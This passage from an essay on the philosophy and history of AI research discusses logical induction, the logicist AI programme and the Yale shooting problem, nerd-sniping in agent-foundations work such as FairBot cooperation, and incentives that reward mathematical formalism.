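Garrabrant and colleagues compare their work on logical induction with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out exactly. The theory's basic method is to consult many predictors, reward the accurate ones and penalize the complicated ones, and this method is now common in machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues write that one can derive useful methods from the theory, but they don't claim that practitioners actually did so. The comparison makes it plausible that logical induction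 will lead to practical methods, but it isn't evidence that it will.

On the third test, Garrabrant and colleagues offered a link to AI design. They thought that scientists would find it easier to design reliable AI systems if they could relate practical shortcuts to an ideal algorithm that they know to behave well. This link depends on future systems reasoning about their own beliefs in a way that resembles the ideal, on the shortcuts preserving some of its good behaviour, and on engineers having a way to check that they do. Garrabrant and colleagues called their work a first step and described no system that anyone had designed or checked in this way. The abstract of a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), presents the result as a theory of reasoners with limited resources and does not mention AI.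 That is normal for a mathematical paper, but a reader who saw only this abstract could not learn what the work was for.

### Judging a young field

The history of logical induction is also a warning against judging too early. The Open Philanthropy Project's reviewers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student, thought "Inductive Coherence" and another MIRI paper were unimportant and the research directions unlikely to be productive. MIRI (2016) replied that the two papers had led directly to logical induction, then unpublished. If so, the reviewers misjudged the work's mathematical value only months before its main result came out.

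However, Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had separately doubted whether the work was relevant to aligning AI systems with human values. Logical induction did not resolve that doubt, because it was another success on the first test. The funder still gave MIRI $500,000 for the coming year and published its reservations alongside the grant. This is fairly close to the public record that Lakatos asked for, except that the funder was willing to pay.

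Several objections to using the criterion on a young field are harder to answer. Lakatos judged series of theories, and a field with two or three papers has no trend to measure. Novelty depends on what rival programmes predict, and a new field may have no rivals. Some theoretical work on alignment is deconfusion, which aims to replace muddled concepts with clear ones, and people doing it may not yet have a hard core to defend. Requiring early predictions could lead them to settle too soon on concepts that are easy to formalize. Lakatos recommended leniency towards new programmes. Cartwright and Frigg apply this to string theory, but leave open how much money physicists should spend on it and what they should give up for it.

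The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. A scientist can accept the established theory because it has solved the most problems, and still work on a newer one because it has been solving problems quickly. Similarly, a young alignment agenda's early results may justify some researchers spending another year on it, even though nobody should yet rely on it to show that an AI system is safe.

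Leniency has to end eventually, but it need not end on all three tests at once. A good formal idea can produce an unplanned theorem within a few years, as logical induction did. Predictions about trained systems take longer, because someone has to connect the idealized reasoner with a system that experimenters can study. A change in a safety team's practice may have to come after both. An agenda with only theorems after three years may be developing normally. If it still has only theorems after fifteen years, its members should have to explain why the other results are late, and their explanation should include a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

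## Logicist AI and its practitioners' criticism of it

Logicist AI aimed to state common-sense knowledge in formal logic and have machines reason from it by deduction or some extension of deduction. Its motivating problem, how to build a machine with common sense, was easy to understand. When the programme was nearly thirty years old, Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, expressed a very simple story in the field's best logics and found that the logics could not determine how it ended. Several of the programme's sharpest critics had helped to build it, and their criticism helps to show how much of the trouble came from drifting away from the motivating problem and how much from a mistaken idea of how to solve it.

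### Common sense as a set of axioms

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed the approach in 1958. He imagined a program that would store facts as sentences in a formal language and deduce from them what to do. In his example, a person is at a desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The program is given the facts that the car is also at home and that one can walk around the home and drive around the county. It deduces that the person should walk to the car and then drive.

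McCarthy preferred sentences to program code because a machine can use a sentence for purposes its designer never foresaw, as Nilsson (1987) explains in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*. Nilsson describes a robot whose job is to paint boxes green. Its memory contains the sentences "everything blue is a box" and "G17 is blue", but not "G17 is a box". If the robot can deduce this, it will paint G17 without further instructions.

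Patrick Hayes made the plan much more ambitious in his "Naive Physics Manifesto" of 1978. McDermott (1987) writes in *A critique of pure reason* that Hayes wanted an all-out effort to formalize everyday knowledge in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". In logic, a model of a set of sentences is any arrangement of objects and relations that makes them all true, and a conclusion follows deductively if it is true in every model of the premises. Hayes thought that defining meaning through models would let researchers study knowledge without being confined to computer programs.

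That freedom was the plan's attraction and also its main risk. A program that lacks some fact about liquids will eventually mishandle a cup of coffee, but the same gap in a set of axioms is hard to notice until somebody poses a problem that depends on the missing fact.

### Defaults and the frame problem

In everyday reasoning, unlike in deduction, a new premise can remove an old conclusion. Hanks and McDermott give the example of a student who meets an advisor on typical Thursdays. The student cannot deduce that next Thursday will be typical, but assumes it will be without evidence against it, and drops the assumption on hearing that the advisor will be away.

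A similar difficulty arises with change. If John wakes up and then eats breakfast, a logical system cannot infer that he is still awake without an axiom that eating breakfast leaves people awake. With 100 facts and 50 kinds of event, a system could need up to 5,000 axioms, nearly all of them specifying that some event leaves some fact unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes called the need for so many such axioms the frame problem.

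Non-monotonic logics, in which new premises can remove conclusions, were meant to solve both problems. Three appeared in a single journal issue in 1980. Raymond Reiter's default logic adds rules of the form "if you believe α, and β is consistent with your beliefs, then believe γ". McCarthy's circumscription marks exceptions with a predicate AB, for "abnormal", and assumes as few exceptions as possible. Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle published the third.

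In circumscription, one model is preferred to another if its abnormalities are a proper subset of the other's and the two agree on everything else. A model is minimal if no other model is preferred to it, and a conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model. McCarthy proposed handling the frame problem with a single rule that a fact true before an event is still true afterwards unless it is abnormal with respect to that event. If John is awake before breakfast, minimizing abnormality should then imply that he is still awake afterwards.

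These logics sometimes rightly leave a question undecided. Suppose Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not. Richard Nixon was both, so the two defaults lead to conflicting outcomes, and only what holds in both counts as a conclusion. Whether he was a pacifist is therefore left open. Leaving a question open is a defect, however, when a story has an obvious ending.

### Load, wait, shoot

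Hanks and McDermott's story, which became known as the Yale shooting problem, has three events. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person. The starting situation is S0, and the events lead to S1, S2 and S3 in turn. There are four axioms:

1. The person is alive in S0.
2. After a load event, the gun is loaded.
3. If a shoot event happens while the gun is loaded, the person is dead afterwards, and being alive was abnormal with respect to that event.
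4. Any fact persists through any event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event.

In the intended model, the gun is loaded in S1 and stays loaded during the wait, so the shot kills the person. The model's only abnormality is that the person does not stay alive through the shooting.

In the unintended model, the gun is also loaded in S1, but its being loaded is abnormal with respect to waiting, so the gun is empty in S2. Axiom 3 concerns only loaded guns, so it has no effect. The person survives by axiom 4, and this model also contains one abnormality.

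A model with no abnormalities is impossible, because the gun would stay loaded and axiom 3 would then require one. Neither model's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so minimization prefers neither. The person is dead in one and alive in the other, so the logic cannot conclude that the shot was fatal. People usually follow the story forwards and assume at each step that nothing odd happens unless something forces it. Minimization compares whole histories at once, so it allows an unexplained event early on if that avoids an explained one later.

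The same thing happened in default logic and in McDermott's own logic, and Hanks and McDermott showed that it did not depend on how one represented time. They thought nobody had noticed because logicians had mostly ignored practical problems and concentrated on technical details, while people working on practical problems had used default rules intuitively, hoping that the theory would eventually support them. Hardly anyone had checked whether the logics gave the intended answers, so one link between the programme and its motivating problem had gone untested for six years.

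### The repairs

Many researchers tried to repair the logics. A bibliography from the European Colloquium on Spatial and Temporal Reasoning (1995) describes the shooting problem as a starting point and reference for many later contributions.

McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, reported a similar example that Vladimir Lifschitz had found with toy blocks. A robot tries to put block A on block B, and then B on block C. A block can't move with something on top of it, so if the first action succeeds, the second fails. Circumscription also permits a model in which the first action fails for no reason and the second succeeds. McCarthy saw that the axiom "if the first succeeds, the second does not" is logically equivalent to "they do not both succeed", which treats the two actions alike. So no method that uses only the models of these axioms can tell which action prevented the other.

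One repair was to give earlier events priority, so that abnormalities happen as late as possible. McCarthy thought this would work for programs of limited scope but pointed out that people also reason about the past from the present. Lawrence Birnbaum's *Rigor mortis* (1991) gives a counterexample of this kind. If we learn that the victim survived the shot, the repaired logic implies that the gun became unloaded in the split second before it was fired. According to Birnbaum, people expect the victim to die because they prefer stories in which events have known causes. They become less sure if a hundred years pass between loading and shooting, or if nobody watches the gun for twenty minutes.

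Birnbaum complained that every proposed solution had severe defects that had nothing to do with logic. He compared the solutions to badly patched programs that work on a handful of examples and fail on small variations. He also asked how the logicists could have missed the role of causes, but this was unfair, because some of them had not. McCarthy had considered representing causes explicitly in 1986, and his *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987) has an appendix on Lifschitz's causal axioms for the shooting problem. Lifschitz's axioms state which events cause which changes, and his approach minimizes causes instead of abnormalities. Waiting does not cause guns to unload, so the gun stays loaded.

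Reiter published the most influential solution in 1991. For each fact, he wrote a single axiom listing everything that can make it true or false:

- The gun is loaded after an event if and only if the event was loading, or the gun was loaded before and the event was not unloading.
- The person is alive after an event if and only if the person was alive before and the event was not a shot from a loaded gun.

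The rest is ordinary deduction. The gun is loaded after the load event and is still loaded after the wait, because waiting does not unload it. The person is therefore dead after the shot. With 100 facts, a system needs 100 axioms of this kind instead of thousands.

Reiter's title promised a simple solution "(sometimes)". His axioms assume that every possible cause of change is on the list, and they handle indirect effects poorly, such as a suitcase's contents moving whenever the suitcase does. The designer still makes the default assumption, but in advance, by deciding that the list is complete. That decision is reasonable for a factory robot but much less so for a gun that nobody has watched for a hundred years.

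### McDermott's recantation

McDermott was a prominent advocate of logic in AI, and McCarthy called his critique a recantation. McDermott had already attacked sloppy thinking in the field in a 1976 essay, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", which mocked programmers who name a procedure UNDERSTAND and then treat the name as evidence that it understands something. He advised them to call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone. People can make the same mistake with logical axioms. Nilsson admitted that a machine with "all boxes are green" in its memory could just as well have had G011 and G023 in place of "box" and "green". The predicate LOADED in the shooting axioms sounds like a fact about guns, but the four axioms allow a "loaded" gun to become unloaded while its owner waits.

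The critique reconstructs the argument for logicism in steps. Programs need a great deal of knowledge, which they must represent somehow. People should write this knowledge down before they write the programs, because otherwise the programming will distract them from getting the knowledge right. The notation needs an account of what its sentences mean, and the only candidate is the one from mathematical logic.

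McDermott thought this argument depends on the unspoken premise that much of thinking is deduction. Without a program, the main way to check whether a set of axioms captures a subject is to see whether the right conclusions follow from them. If people mostly reach their conclusions in some other way, the check is no use. McDermott had come to believe that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". Someone who sees an empty soda cup and infers how it got that way has not deduced it, because other explanations are always possible. People also don't usually prove that a plan will work before they act on it.

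He then examined several defences of logicism. One is that deduction is an idealization of ordinary reasoning. But even a reasoner with unlimited time and memory could not deduce how the cup became empty, so the idealization leaves out what needs explaining. Another is that logicists are only fixing a precise vocabulary, which programs can then use in any way. In that case, however, deducing conclusions from the axioms no longer tests whether the vocabulary is any good.

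A more ambitious defence adds a second theory of how to use the knowledge in the first. McDermott considered what a program would need to know to decide whether a paper clip could serve as a key ring. It would need facts about shapes, holes and bending wire, and a detailed account of how to search these facts. He thought if such theories could do anything at all, "we might as well admit that we are programming after all". A related defence is based on logic programming, which uses deduction as a programming technique. Logic programming shows that deduction is sometimes useful, but not that it accounts for most thought.

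The last defence was non-monotonic logic. Besides raising the shooting problem, McDermott objected that it is uncomputable. To apply a default, a reasoner must know that its beliefs do not imply the contrary. First-order logic has no general procedure for establishing this, because a proof that has not turned up after a long search may still turn up later.

### The replies

*Computational Intelligence* published McDermott's critique in 1987 together with a set of replies. David Israel's reply, *On McDermott's First Critique* (1987), began by recalling ex-communists and defrocked priests who become more hostile than lifelong opponents, though he thought McDermott too reasonable to be quite like them. Israel had already made his own criticism in a 1980 paper, "What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic?", where he argued that the inventors of non-monotonic logic had mistaken a question about when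 it is sensible to adopt or give up a belief for a question about what follows from what.

Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott, his former co-author, and took a view close to Israel's. In his view, reasoning is something an agent does, and most deductions an agent could make are a waste of time. Two agents with the same beliefs can be competent or comatose, depending on what they want. A default, on this view, is a preference for making a certain assumption. Doyle still wanted researchers to formalize rather than simply start programming, but he wanted them to formalize preferences and plans as well as beliefs.

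Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, objected to writing down the knowledge before building the program. They built expert systems, programs that imitate specialists, and had learned that textbooks leave out much of what experts know. The missing knowledge came to light when an expert watched the program do something stupid. They thought logic was good for showing that a line of reasoning is sound but not for finding it.

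Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, thought that McDermott had missed the worst problem, inconsistency. One small theory may imply that a nuclear plant is safe on a certain day and another that it is not, and deduction cannot determine which to believe. A machine that reasons by deduction could also prove anything from one contradiction in its memory, because A implies "A or B" for any B, and "A or B" together with not-A implies B.

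According to Birnbaum, McCarthy answered this at a 1987 workshop by proposing to qualify every belief with "unless something is abnormal", combine all the theories, and minimize abnormality. Birnbaum replied that logicians had struggled to work out what circumscription implied for three or four beliefs about a gun, so nobody could hope to know what it implied for a large body of knowledge. The combined theory would be consistent, but its builders would no longer know what it implied. The argument is strong because the shooting problem had surprised even experts.

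In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), McCarthy conceded that Hayes's manifesto was on the wrong track, that no one had yet written down what people know independently of how they use it, and that serious problems remained even in toy worlds. But he regarded logic as the only available approach. He thought the only way to beat the logicists was to find an approach that was "a lot better and isn't just logic in disguise", and he bet that anyone who tried would end up reintroducing most of logic. In *Logic in AI* he added that he would continue even if things were as bad as McDermott claimed, "largely because that's what I know how to do". This reason was honest, but it would keep people working on any programme, whatever its prospects.

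*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), an unsigned draft in McCarthy's files, makes a better case. It argues that the question to ask is which inferences people can usefully make by deduction, whether or not they normally do. Seeing that a computer program tests for prime numbers became a deduction only when somebody gave the programming language a formal semantics. Each time mathematicians brought another part of the world within reach of deduction, it took years of slow work, and the draft predicts the same for common-sense physics.

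Nilsson's defence rests on the claim that designers may invent whatever objects and relations make their machine perform well, and revise them when it does not. Birnbaum accepted much of this and credited logicists with emphasizing what a machine knows over how it computes. But he thought they had abandoned their own insight, because they had shown that the hard problem was choosing the right concepts and then spent their time on the formal properties of notations. He also thought they had reversed their priorities by embracing deduction to justify using logic.

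Birnbaum also cited evidence that knowledge is not independent of its use. In 1969 Cordell Green applied a general theorem prover to problems such as the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs. Whether the program found a solution depended critically on how Green phrased the axioms, even when the phrasings were logically equivalent.

### Languages restricted for the sake of theorems

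Other researchers were designing languages for defining concepts so that a program could work out which concepts include which others. In 1984 Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman showed that a small change in the language could make this much harder to compute. Their simpler language could express "a person who has a child" and "a person all of whose children are doctors", but not "a person who has a child who is a doctor". A program could always compare two definitions in this language quickly. Adding a construct that allows the third definition makes the worst cases intractable, as far as anyone knows. They concluded that general-purpose systems should leave out such constructs, so that answers would always be correct and prompt.

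Doyle and Ramesh Patil, who had worked on programs for medical diagnosis, criticized this policy in "Two Theses of Knowledge Representation" (1991). They argued that the restrictions were so severe that supposedly general-purpose systems were no longer generally useful. Users who needed a missing construct had to express the knowledge elsewhere, where the system's guarantees did not apply. Doyle and Patil said designers should judge a system by how useful it was to its users, rather than by its correctness, completeness and worst-case speed.

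This is a clearer case of drift than the shooting problem. Fast comparison was a good intermediate goal, since a slow system doesn't help anyone, but it became the standard by which researchers judged a language and the subject of their theorems. Later work supports Doyle and Patil on worst cases. From the late 1990s, programs with terrible worst cases handled much richer languages quickly on definitions that people actually write.

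Restricting a language can work well if the restrictions suit its use. SNOMED CT, a medical terminology with more than 300,000 concepts, relies on a small language that guarantees fast comparison and works well because its designers chose restrictions that suit medicine. It can express "has an infection caused by a bacterium", the kind of definition that the 1984 language ruled out, but it cannot express "all of whose" definitions, which the 1984 language allowed.

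### Where logic succeeded

Logic has been very successful in databases. A database query is essentially a formula of first-order logic, and answering it usually involves a default. If an airline's table lists no flight from Oslo to Lima, the system concludes that there is none, and it withdraws that conclusion when someone adds one. Reiter named this the closed-world assumption in 1978. It works because the airline decides which flights exist and keeps a complete list.

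Verification is another success. Engineers use logical tools to prove that a chip or program meets its specification, and hardware companies took this much more seriously after a faulty division circuit in the Pentium processor cost Intel $475 million in 1994. The idealization is close to reality here because a chip's design is already a formal object. The unsigned draft predicted this for programs, but the hopes expressed in it for common-sense physics have not come true in the same way.

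Work on non-monotonic logic also led to answer set programming, in which a user states the conditions a solution must satisfy and a solver finds one. People have used such programs for scheduling and planning. By the three tests of progress, non-monotonic logic succeeded as mathematics and found some uses, but contributed little to building machines with common sense.

Some leading logicists later made this criticism themselves. In 1998, Ernest Davis observed that research on everyday physics had moved from Hayes's single large theory to microworlds, each covering a small range of phenomena. In 2015, he and Gary Marcus wrote that progress on common sense had been extremely slow. In a 2013 lecture, Levesque described "serial silver bulletism", a habit in AI of believing that one method will solve everything and that earlier researchers who believed this about another method were naive.

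Levesque had also proposed a test of common sense in 2011, the Winograd Schema Challenge. A typical question is what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", and then what it refers to when "big" is replaced with "small". Many logicists expected that a program would need explicit knowledge about objects and containers to answer. By 2019, systems based on language models, which learn to predict text, were scoring above 90 percent. Davis and several colleagues reviewed the result in "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge" and did not think these systems had common sense. Language models have since improved greatly and now routinely answer questions like the one about Fred, including versions in which he survives.

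### Drift or a wrong assumption

The logicists' central assumption was that people could write down common sense as explicit sentences, largely independently of how it would be used, and that machines could then reason from those sentences mostly by deduction. If the main trouble had been drift from the motivating problem, a logicist project that stuck to that problem should have done much better.

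Douglas Lenat began such a project, Cyc, in 1984 to write down everyday knowledge by hand. His team spent more than a thousand person-years on it and entered millions of assertions. Cyc was not purely logicist, since it divided its knowledge into small theories that could contradict one another and used many special-purpose reasoning methods. But it kept the assumption that people can write down common sense, and it did not prove theorems for their own sake. It found some commercial uses but did not produce a machine with general common sense.

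Language models also support the criticism of logicist AI. They acquired most of their everyday knowledge from text without anyone writing axioms, and few of their inferences are deductions. They come close to meeting McCarthy's condition for beating the logicists. McCarthy's bet on logic was partly right, though, because language models now write formal proofs for other software to check, which is roughly the role that Bobrow and Stefik had recommended for logic. Still, the success of another method does not prove that the logicists' method could never have worked. Logicists also wanted to understand what common-sense knowledge consists of, and nobody can learn that by examining a language model.

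The wrong assumption therefore probably caused most of the failure, and drift mainly delayed its discovery. The papers that tried to repair the shooting problem show one sign of degeneration, since their questions come only from earlier papers, but the shooting problem itself came from asking whether the logics could do what people wanted. Hanks and McDermott needed only four axioms and some reasoning by hand to test this. Someone could have done the same in 1980, but logicians thought of such examples as applications, and the people working on applications trusted the logicians.

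## Nerd-sniping and the choice of problems

McCarthy said he would carry on with logic largely because he knew how to do it. Researchers also stay with a problem because they can't stop thinking about it. Nerd-sniping is slang for capturing a capable person's attention with a puzzle that is absorbing whether or not it matters.

The term comes from "Nerd Sniping" (2007), a strip in Randall Munroe's web comic *xkcd*. A man waits by a road until a physicist is halfway across, then holds up a sign with the problem of finding the resistance between two points a knight's move apart on an infinite square grid of one-ohm resistors. The physicist stops to think, and a truck speeds through the spot where he was standing. The man scores two points for a physicist and would get three for a mathematician.

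According to explain xkcd's *356*, a fan-written page about the comic, Munroe had been absorbed by the puzzle himself after meeting it in a parody of an aptitude test that Google had published. He and a professor filled a blackboard without making progress, and he was irritated to learn that it was really a research problem in physics. Less than a month after the comic appeared, some of its readers on a mathematics mailing list were working on the grid too. In the thread *xkcd points out dangers of math fun* (2008), Eugene Salamin gave a formula for the resistance between any two points, and Fred Lunnon matched it to a published one.

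### Curiosity, ease and ambition

A nerd-sniped person spends time on a puzzle before asking whether it is important enough to work on, whereas someone who is merely curious can wonder about a question, decide that it isn't important, and go back to work.

Nerd-sniping also differs from looking only where results are easy to get. Researchers who follow von Neumann's line of least resistance choose problems their methods can already solve, whereas a sniped researcher is attracted by difficulty and may spend years without a result. Both habits can draw research away from its motivating problem, but a funder who guards against easy papers will not notice a researcher stuck on a very hard and irrelevant question.

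Career incentives are another, separate cause. Journals and funders reward some kinds of work more than others, and researchers respond to this. A nerd-sniped researcher would work on the puzzle even without pay or recognition, so changing the rewards would not be enough to make them switch problems.

### Why some problems absorb people

The resistor grid is a good trap because anyone who has taken school physics can understand the question, and the easiest case can be solved quickly. Suppose someone feeds one amp into a point of the grid and lets it flow away to infinity. By symmetry, a quarter of an amp leaves through each of the four neighbouring resistors. If someone instead draws one amp out at an adjacent point, a quarter of an amp arrives through each of that point's four resistors. When the two situations are added together, one amp enters at the first point and leaves at the second,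 and half an amp passes through the resistor between them. Since that resistor is one ohm, the voltage across it is half a volt, so the resistance between adjacent points is half an ohm.

This argument takes a minute, and it makes the knight's-move problem look almost as easy. But symmetry no longer determines the answer, because the current reaches the second point by many unequal routes. The exact value is 4/π − 1/2, or about 0.773 ohms, and finding it takes much more advanced methods.

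A problem with a clean statement, quick feedback and visible difficulty keeps people working on it. These qualities overlap with the ones in von Neumann's account of mathematical taste, which also includes a surprising twist in the solution, so a mathematician's training strengthens the attraction. A problem can have all of these qualities even if its answer matters to no one but the person working on it.

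Many AI safety questions lack the features that make a problem absorbing. Someone who asks whether an AI system will deceive its overseers once it is more capable than they are must first decide what counts as deception, may wait months for evidence, and may never settle the question. People who care about safety but choose problems by how absorbing they are will tend to pass over questions like this.

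Agent foundations has a puzzle as attractive as the resistor grid, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, uses it to interest them in the field. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, but if one has an extra space in its code, both defect.

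FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a fixed system of logic S, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Let two programmers write their own versions of FairBot, and let A be the statement that both programs cooperate. If S proves A, then each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. This can be proved in S from the programs' code, so S proves Prov(A) → A, where Prov(A) means that A is provable in S. By Löb's theorem, S proves A, so both programs cooperate. Nobody can exploit a FairBot as long as S proves only true statements, because it never cooperates without a proof that its opponent will. A real program can search only proofs up to some length, but similar arguments work if the limit is large enough.

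Löb's theorem, which blocked an agent from trusting its successor, here produces trust between strangers, the kind of twist von Neumann had in mind. The result also bears on a practical question, since *Math for AI safety* suggests that games between programs are a natural model for AI agents that do business with one another. However, it notes that some researchers prefer strategies in which each program simulates the other, as more robust and less mind-bending than Löb's theorem. An engineer would count both as advantages, but a reader drawn to the puzzle might still prefer the approach with the twist.

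### The charge in alignment

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi made the field's best-known accusation of nerd-sniping in an online discussion in November 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had written that most work in the field seemed to him "mostly fake or pointless or predictable", and Shimi replied angrily in a comment he called a rant.

He complained that some newcomers were nerd-sniped by MIRI's older work because it was the most formal part of the field, and so lost most of what matters about alignment. Others, he said, lacked the mathematics and concluded that they could not contribute. He had mentored three such people, who could think well about alignment but had to be persuaded that they didn't need advanced mathematics. He found this especially sad because he valued Yudkowsky's and MIRI's early philosophical work more than their formal work.

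Only the complaint about attraction concerns nerd-sniping. The mentees were intimidated, and intimidation depends on who has status in a field. Three people are a small sample, and Shimi didn't count the newcomers whom formal work had drawn in. Some of these newcomers may have worried about AI first and then learned the logic because they thought it was necessary.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected several of Shimi's claims:

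- MIRI did not have contempt for experiments. About four and a half years earlier it had announced that it was moving substantial resources away from agent foundations, and its newer research relied heavily on software experiments.
- Yudkowsky's judgement covered MIRI too. He thought that nothing anyone had done was close to enough.
- MIRI already supported several people whom Shimi had praised. It employed Evan Hubinger and paid for some of Stuart Armstrong's research, and Yudkowsky had singled out Armstrong and Paul Christiano for unusually good work.

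Bensinger's corrections mostly concern MIRI's opinion of other people's research and do not address the complaint about attraction. The change of direction in 2017 is some evidence against that complaint, since people who could not leave their puzzles would not have moved. But MIRI had also written that anyone who was not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work, because it approached the same sort of problem from new angles. Bensinger accepted that MIRI had once put nearly all its research effort into decision theory, logic and related work, and that outsiders could reasonably still think it did.

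Shimi later apologized for his tone, which he called needlessly aggressive and uncharitable, and for attacking MIRI's choice of research when he was really frustrated about something else. He still thought MIRI had influenced newcomers who felt they shouldn't do experiments. But he conceded that newcomers should perhaps question themselves in that way, because the work they most enjoyed might not be the best route to alignment. That reasoning applies to people who love experiments as much as to people who love proofs.

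Ben Pace, another participant in the discussion, asked Shimi how the research he favoured was supposed to lead to success. Shimi wrote that this made him consider the route to success, and not only whether people were producing valuable knowledge. Someone who has been nerd-sniped by experiments can fail to answer Pace's question just as easily.

Another researcher in the discussion had found none of the work on decision theory and cooperation between programs useful for his own research. He observed that one would expect this if some people had been nerd-sniped, but also if they had reasonable beliefs that he didn't share or hadn't made the effort to understand. He was reluctant to criticize because, as he rightly noted, the two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside.

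### An early contributor's view

A 2026 comment is better evidence because it comes from someone inside the field. It responds to Richard Ngo's retrospective on AI alignment, which is also the subject of *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*. Ngo regretted that most alignment research no longer aimed at scientific insight, but he thought well of agent foundations. The commenter had entered agent foundations very early and wrote that the paper on Löbian cooperation cites them for its main result. They saw little connection between the field and the AI systems now in development, and called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. They loved the work, disliked overselling, and left it to others to decide whether the field deserved money or prestige.

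The commenter is probably Vladimir Slepnev. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which set out the FairBot argument after a MIRI workshop, thanks him and cites his unpublished draft on self-referential algorithms for cooperation. It also thanks many other people, so this is not certain.

The commenter chose the subject for pleasure and admits it, which does no harm to the motivating problem because they don't claim to be solving it. The comment doesn't show that other people in agent foundations share this motive, or settle whether the theory could matter for later systems that differ from present ones. But it rules out one easy defence, that anyone who understood the results well enough to contribute would see their importance for safety.

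### The defence from curiosity

Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski gave the best defence of choosing problems by curiosity in "Embedded Curiosities" (2018), the last part of a series about agents that belong to the world they reason about. They explained that they had presented their problems as intellectual puzzles because they mostly did not connect each one directly to a particular way an AI system could fail, as readers who expect every problem to be a safety strategy would want. They thought people's basic concepts of agency were wrong, and that developers would be in a bad position if they still relied on those concepts when they built powerful systems.

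They claimed that curiosity has practical advantages, not that it was the ultimate reason for the work. A curious person goes towards whatever confuses them and checks assumptions that others take for granted. A person who constantly asks whether the work is useful is tempted to rely on shaky premises, because these lead to a conclusion sooner. The history of logicist AI gives this argument some support, since logicists believed for years that they had a useful method and did not look hard at the assumption behind it.

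Curiosity is an imperfect guide to problems because being confused feels much the same whether or not the confusion matters. The resistor grid puzzle is confusing too. Formal work also creates new confusions, because each definition raises new questions. Curiosity is a better guide when the confusion concerns a concept people already have to use, such as what it means for a system to have a goal, than when it concerns the behaviour of a definition the researcher introduced last year.

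Wei Dai, who has worked on decision theory for many years and proposed one of the theories studied in agent foundations, gave a more modest account in a 2019 post, "On the purposes of decision theory research". He hoped to learn about the nature of rationality and philosophy, understand how flawed decision procedures could make AI systems fail, make progress on puzzles such as free will, and put human rationality on firmer foundations. He did not expect to find the correct decision theory for programmers to build into a powerful AI, or to help prove that a particular system was free of flaws.

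Dai is hard to accuse of drift because he promised so little. But only one of his four purposes is directly about AI safety. A funder who cares only about safety should value the work for that purpose and for whatever indirect help the other three provide.

### If the justification failed tomorrow

One way to test whether a motivating problem guides a researcher is to ask whether they would change problems if someone convinced them that the safety justification for their work was wrong.

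If the answer is no, something other than safety is enough to keep them there. It may be the puzzle, or habit, as McCarthy admitted it was for him. The 2026 commenter has more or less given this answer already. Dai could give it without contradicting himself, since three of his purposes would survive the refutation.

Nerd-sniping can still lead to good mathematics, as it did for John Conway, who told a story that closely resembles the xkcd comic about it. H. S. M. Coxeter had given a lecture in Cambridge and asked for a unified proof of something he could prove only in selected cases. Conway saw the solution while crossing the road, stopped, and was hit by a truck. He limped back to tell Coxeter, and they wrote a joint paper on the theorem, which Conway called "the murder weapon".

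A "no" also doesn't show that the researcher is insincere or that the safety justification is false. People often have two reasons for what they do, either of which would be enough. A surgeon may love operating and still operate only on patients who need it. Likewise, a researcher may enjoy logic for its own sake and still choose which problems in logic to work on based on their relevance to safety.

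A person who would drop the work if its justification failed can still be wrong about that justification. They may also never look closely enough to discover that it has failed, and enjoying the puzzle gives them a reason not to look.

The thought experiment also relies on people predicting their own behaviour, which they do badly, so actual partial refutations are better evidence. Armstrong's point about probabilistic reasoning weakened the case for studying agents that act only on proofs, and Demski and his colleagues later dropped such agents but kept the question of trust. People behave this way when they care about the question more than the technique. Continuing to refine the proof-based agents for their own sake would have been harder to defend.

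Researchers can also check whether they usually choose elegant problems with weak ties to safety over clumsy ones with strong ties. Their past papers are a more reliable guide than their intentions. One elegant choice means little, since the elegant problem is sometimes the important one. But if they have chosen the elegant problem every time, each time with a new argument for its importance, they are probably choosing problems for their elegance and finding the arguments afterward.

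## Incentives that reward impressive formalism

Most researchers have to publish papers, find jobs and win grants. If mathematics impresses the people who decide on these, whether or not it helps solve the motivating problem, a field can drift away from that problem even if none of its researchers finds its puzzles absorbing. Critics usually claim that readers overrate mathematics, that reviewers reward difficulty more than relevance, and that authors respond by adding formalism. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, authors might pad their papers with theorems because they wrongly believe that reviewers want them.

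### Readers and equations

For *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 people online who had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research reports. They read the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology, and judged the quality of the research. Eriksson had added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one of the abstracts. According to Good Authority's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2013), the sentence introduced a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects" and gave its equation, which made no sense in either abstract. Some participants saw the equation in the anthropology abstract and others in the sociology one, so a difference in quality between the two studies could not produce the effect by itself.

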